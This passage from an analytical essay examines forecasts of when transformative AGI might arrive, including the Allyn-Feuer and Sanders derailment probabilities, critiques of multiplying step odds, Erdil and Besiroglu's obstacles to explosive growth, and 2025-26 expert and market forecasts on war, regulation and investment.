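|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | Not a constraint |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% | 90% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay themselves | 90% | 95% |
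| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The chance of escaping all five kinds of derailment by 2043 is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38.

So they thought it more likely than not that something would derail AI even if the technology was on course. But their forecast was low mainly because of the technical steps. With no risk of derailment, it would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

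The chance of avoiding derailment rises to about 72% when the deadline is 2100, even though there is far more time for things to go wrong. An event counts as a derailment only if it pushes transformative AGI past the deadline. A war that delayed AI by twenty years would prevent transformative AGI by 2043 but might not prevent it by 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore treat most potential derailments as delays.

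An intelligence explosion could also begin before all ten steps were complete. AI research needs few robots, and a company might pay much more than $25 an hour for a good artificial researcher.

### Where the derailment odds come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that an economic depression derails AI progress at 5%. They count one slump that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, the Great Depression, which implies a chance of 0.5% a year, or about 10% over twenty years. They assume that half of such slumps would delay AI past 2043.

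A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and counting one depression in the past hundred years would double it. The assumption about delay is also a guess. They note that American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the 1930s, but company laboratories hired more researchers in the same years. The 5% does not cover a collapse in AI investment without a general depression. Part of that risk appears in the step for chips and power, where they doubt that investors would pay for enormous capacity with uncertain returns.

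The war estimate draws on more evidence. In 2021, six forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 14% that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. At a constant rate, that implies a 36% chance over fifteen years. Other forecasts put the chance of a great-power war by 2043 at between 20% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards the lower figures, then raised their estimate to 40% because a country about to lose its economic and military standing to a rival's AI might attack. They thought three-quarters of such wars would delay AI enough to matter, so they put the chance of derailment by war at 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%.

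For pandemics, they start from a study that implies a 1% yearly risk of an outbreak as deadly as the influenza of 1918, or 18% over twenty years. Many such outbreaks would come too late, or do too little damage, to delay AI past 2043. They put the chance of such a delay at 5% from natural pandemics and another 5% from engineered ones.

The 30% chance that regulation derails progress is their own judgment. They expect governments to act when cheap machines that think and talk begin to threaten people's jobs. They also give a 10% chance that early AGI systems will slow progress, perhaps by warning people of the danger.

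The list leaves out population decline, which is reasonable for a twenty-year forecast because even the earliest projected peak in world population is thirty years away.

### The trouble with multiplying

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten numbers below 100% almost guarantees a small result. They give a well-known example of how this can make an estimate too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown unusual strength, so his chance at the sixth is probably better than even.

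Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they avoided this mistake by estimating the probability of each step assuming the previous ones had succeeded. For example, they expected that in a world close to AGI, chip factories would multiply faster and wars would be more likely. They also kept the steps general, so that many technical routes would count as success. They cite the 41% for 2100 as evidence that their method can produce a high number.

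Critics found places where the forecast doesn't seem to apply the assumption consistently. The war estimate depends heavily on Taiwan, but if industry had already built enough chip factories for transformative AGI, many of them would probably be elsewhere. A co-author called this a great criticism and accepted that the odds might be too closely tied to today's chip industry. Critics also pointed out that heavy regulation would slow research and chip-making, so a world that had completed the technical steps would probably have avoided it already. The forecast therefore counts part of the regulation risk twice.

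The depression estimate has a similar weakness. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a pandemic could cause a depression, but they base the odds of depression on the long-run record, without assuming that the world has avoided pandemics and wars. The error is small, because removing the risk of depression entirely would raise the chance that AI progress is not derailed only from 38% to 40%.

A more damaging criticism is that the forecast includes events that slow AI but none that speed it up. One critic suggested three: a race between countries, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and rapid economic growth that pours money into AI. If each had a 5% chance of putting transformative AGI back on schedule, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The forecast then becomes

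0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14,

where 0.01 is the chance that the technology was on course anyway. That is more than thirty times the original figure. Even at 1% each, the total would be about 3%.

The critic admitted that boosts and setbacks are not quite symmetrical. If AI were going to miss the date by decades, only an enormous boost could rescue it, while a modest setback could derail a project that was barely on time. But the authors agreed that including boosts would give much higher numbers and said it was "very reasonable to do so". All three boosts have since happened to some degree: governments now treat AI as a contest, AI speeds up AI research, and investment has soared.

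### The technical steps since 2023

The forecast for chips and power has held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described a path that felt aggressive to them, with Nvidia's data-centre revenue growing by 50% a year to $36 trillion in 2042. That path implies about $55 billion in 2026, but Nvidia's total revenue in a single quarter of that year was $115.8 billion, most of it from data centres. They also called $1 trillion for power plants far more than any previous private investment, but the four largest hyperscalers may together spend that much on AI in 2027. However, revenue growth overstates the growth in chips because prices have also risen, and the paper's highest estimates of what AGI might need are still far out of reach.

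The 16% for running costs depended on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. At the lower figure, matching one person would take about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. AI companies sell models that complete day-long software tasks, which they could not do if each copy needed close to that much hardware, so the estimate was probably far too high for this kind of work. Epoch AI's tests on its own office work suggest that reliability is now a bigger obstacle than cost.

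Part of the step on learning is also out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI would have to learn many skills slowly, one attempt after another, as people do. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons suggests that this has not held AI back much in software. Their concern still applies to skills AI can practise only in the physical world, and robots remain a separate hurdle.

They doubted that AI would accelerate its own development. They pointed out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, but British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the eighteenth century. In terms of the idea production function, they expected r to stay below 1. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against a slow start, though it does not show that r is above 1.

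If all five technical steps were certain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method would give 38% instead of 0.4%, and derailment would be the only reason left for doubt. But the 38% covers twenty years. If the risk were constant, the chance of avoiding all five derailments for three years would be about 86%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower derailment odds.

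### Obstacles to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked a related question: if AI becomes able to do most or all of the work people do, will the world economy grow by more than 30% a year at some point this century? They reviewed nine objections and rated the chance that each would prevent such growth.

| Chance of preventing explosive growth | Obstacles |
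|---|---|
| 10–33% | Regulation; shortages of inputs such as land and energy; slow automation; AI that does not reliably do what people want; growth that official statistics miss |
| 1–10% | Research that proves too hard; a preference for human-made goods and services; the modest effects of earlier technologies; physical limits |

Their range for regulation includes the 30% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave, but the two estimates are for different outcomes. A five-year ban might be enough to stop a forecast for 2043 from coming true, while regulation could prevent explosive growth this century only if it lasted for decades. The relevant kinds of regulation also differ, since a rule that kept AI out of hospitals and courtrooms would reduce economic growth but do little to stop AI from improving itself.

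Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Governments cooperate only imperfectly on arms control because the weapons are so valuable. Their historical example is Britain, which restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the restrictions. Smuggling a cotton-spinning machine was easier than hiding a data centre would be, so the example is a better guide to the spread of AI methods than to the control of chips.

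They also warn against multiplying the nine ratings as if the obstacles were independent. Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges would give about a 24% chance of escaping all nine, which is lower than their own estimate of 33% to 66% for explosive growth. The obstacles tend to be correlated because they partly depend on how good AI turns out to be at solving problems. If AI is very good at this, it will help people get around both shortages and research difficulties. If it is disappointing, automation will be slower and governments will give up less by regulating AI.

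The nine obstacles do not include war, pandemics, economic depression or population decline, so a high chance of avoiding all nine does not mean a high chance of avoiding everything that could stop an intelligence explosion.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys put transformative AI much closer than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance by 2039.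 This definition is easier to meet than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, since it requires no robots and allows higher costs, but removing the robot step from their 2023 forecast would raise it only to 0.7%.

The 80% chance of AGI this century also limits how likely a lasting halt can be, because the remaining 20% covers every reason AGI might not arrive, including technical failure and every stopper.

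In March 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing, for safety reasons, all training runs above a certain size. By mid-2025 the 85 forecasters who answered put the chance at 2.5%.

Experts think governments are more likely to act. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, that asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. A restriction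 on public release could still leave a company free to use the model for its own research.

A treaty would do more. Traders on a small play-money prediction market have put the chance of an international moratorium on frontier AGI development before 2034 at 23%. To count, the moratorium must be seriously enforced, so something like the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would qualify. But so few people have bet, and for such small stakes, that the figure reflects little more than their personal opinions. Even if the figure is right, a treaty could come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion.

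The risk of war over Taiwan looks low in the short term, but even a low risk adds up over many years. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which combines many people's forecasts, gave a 1% chance that China's military would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, also left Taiwan out of its top geopolitical risks for 2026. If the risk stayed at 1% every six months, it would reach 6% over three years and 29% by the end of 2042. The 29% figure is close to what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for Taiwan, so the newer forecast does not contradict theirs.

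Forecasts of an investment crash are much vaguer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the market value of top AI companies, per employee, would be $13 million or less in 2026, compared with $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. A fall of only 8% would meet that threshold, and a company can raise the figure by dismissing staff. Some panellists attributed high valuations to a bubble. A 2026 risk report by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Chinese university, lists a partial bursting of the AI bubble and a US government debt crisis among the dangers developing in parallel.

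The United States had twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020, about one every six years, so another within three years would not be surprising. But most recessions are far too mild to halt research, and even the severe one of 2008–09 barely reduced American companies' research spending. The chance of a recession is therefore much higher than the chance that one derails AI.

The same institute's risk survey also covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from causes related to AI. A war or pandemic on that scale would probably stop AI research for years. But most of the forecast risk comes from AI itself, and by the time AI can cause such a catastrophe, an intelligence explosion may already have begun.

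### When one stopper affects another

Events that could derail AI progress can cause one another. A pandemic or a war can cause a depression, and even the threat of war can deter investors from funding new chip factories. McGuire and Ottinger estimate in *Formosa* that an invasion of Taiwan would raise the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 by about 1.5 percentage points. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points of this, and AI and biological risks for the other 0.6.

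One stopper can also remove another. A war between the United States and China would almost certainly end a treaty that limited chip use and depended on their inspectors, and both governments would want AI for their armed forces. But the war would probably also shut TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave them "not operable", because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. New chips would become scarce, which would slow an intelligence explosion that needed more compute. The end of the treaty would also lift the limits on existing chips, which might hasten an explosion that could run on them.

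A slump could make AI regulation stricter or looser. AI companies with less money could spend less on lobbying, and workers who had lost their jobs might demand limits on automation. Politicians would also have less to lose by restricting an industry that no longer seemed to be driving growth. But a government afraid of falling behind might subsidise AI companies and relax the rules that raise their costs. The outcome would probably depend on whether voters blamed AI for the slump.

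These links change the chance that nothing derails AI. Suppose regulation and war each derail AI in 30 of 100 possible futures, the odds Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for 2043.

| | Both | War only | Regulation only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| Tend to happen together | 18 | 12 | 12 | 58 |
| Tend to prevent each other | 3 | 27 | 27 | 43 |

If fear of AI makes both war and regulation more likely, the second row applies, and AI progress avoids derailment in 58 futures instead of 49. If war tends to destroy treaties, the third row is closer, and AI progress avoids derailment in 43. The individual odds are the same in every row, so they aren't enough to determine the joint odds.

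The second row also has twice as many futures in which both stoppers occur. These could bring the longest delays, because a country that lost its chip supply in a war would also have to lift its own restrictions before AI research could fully recover.
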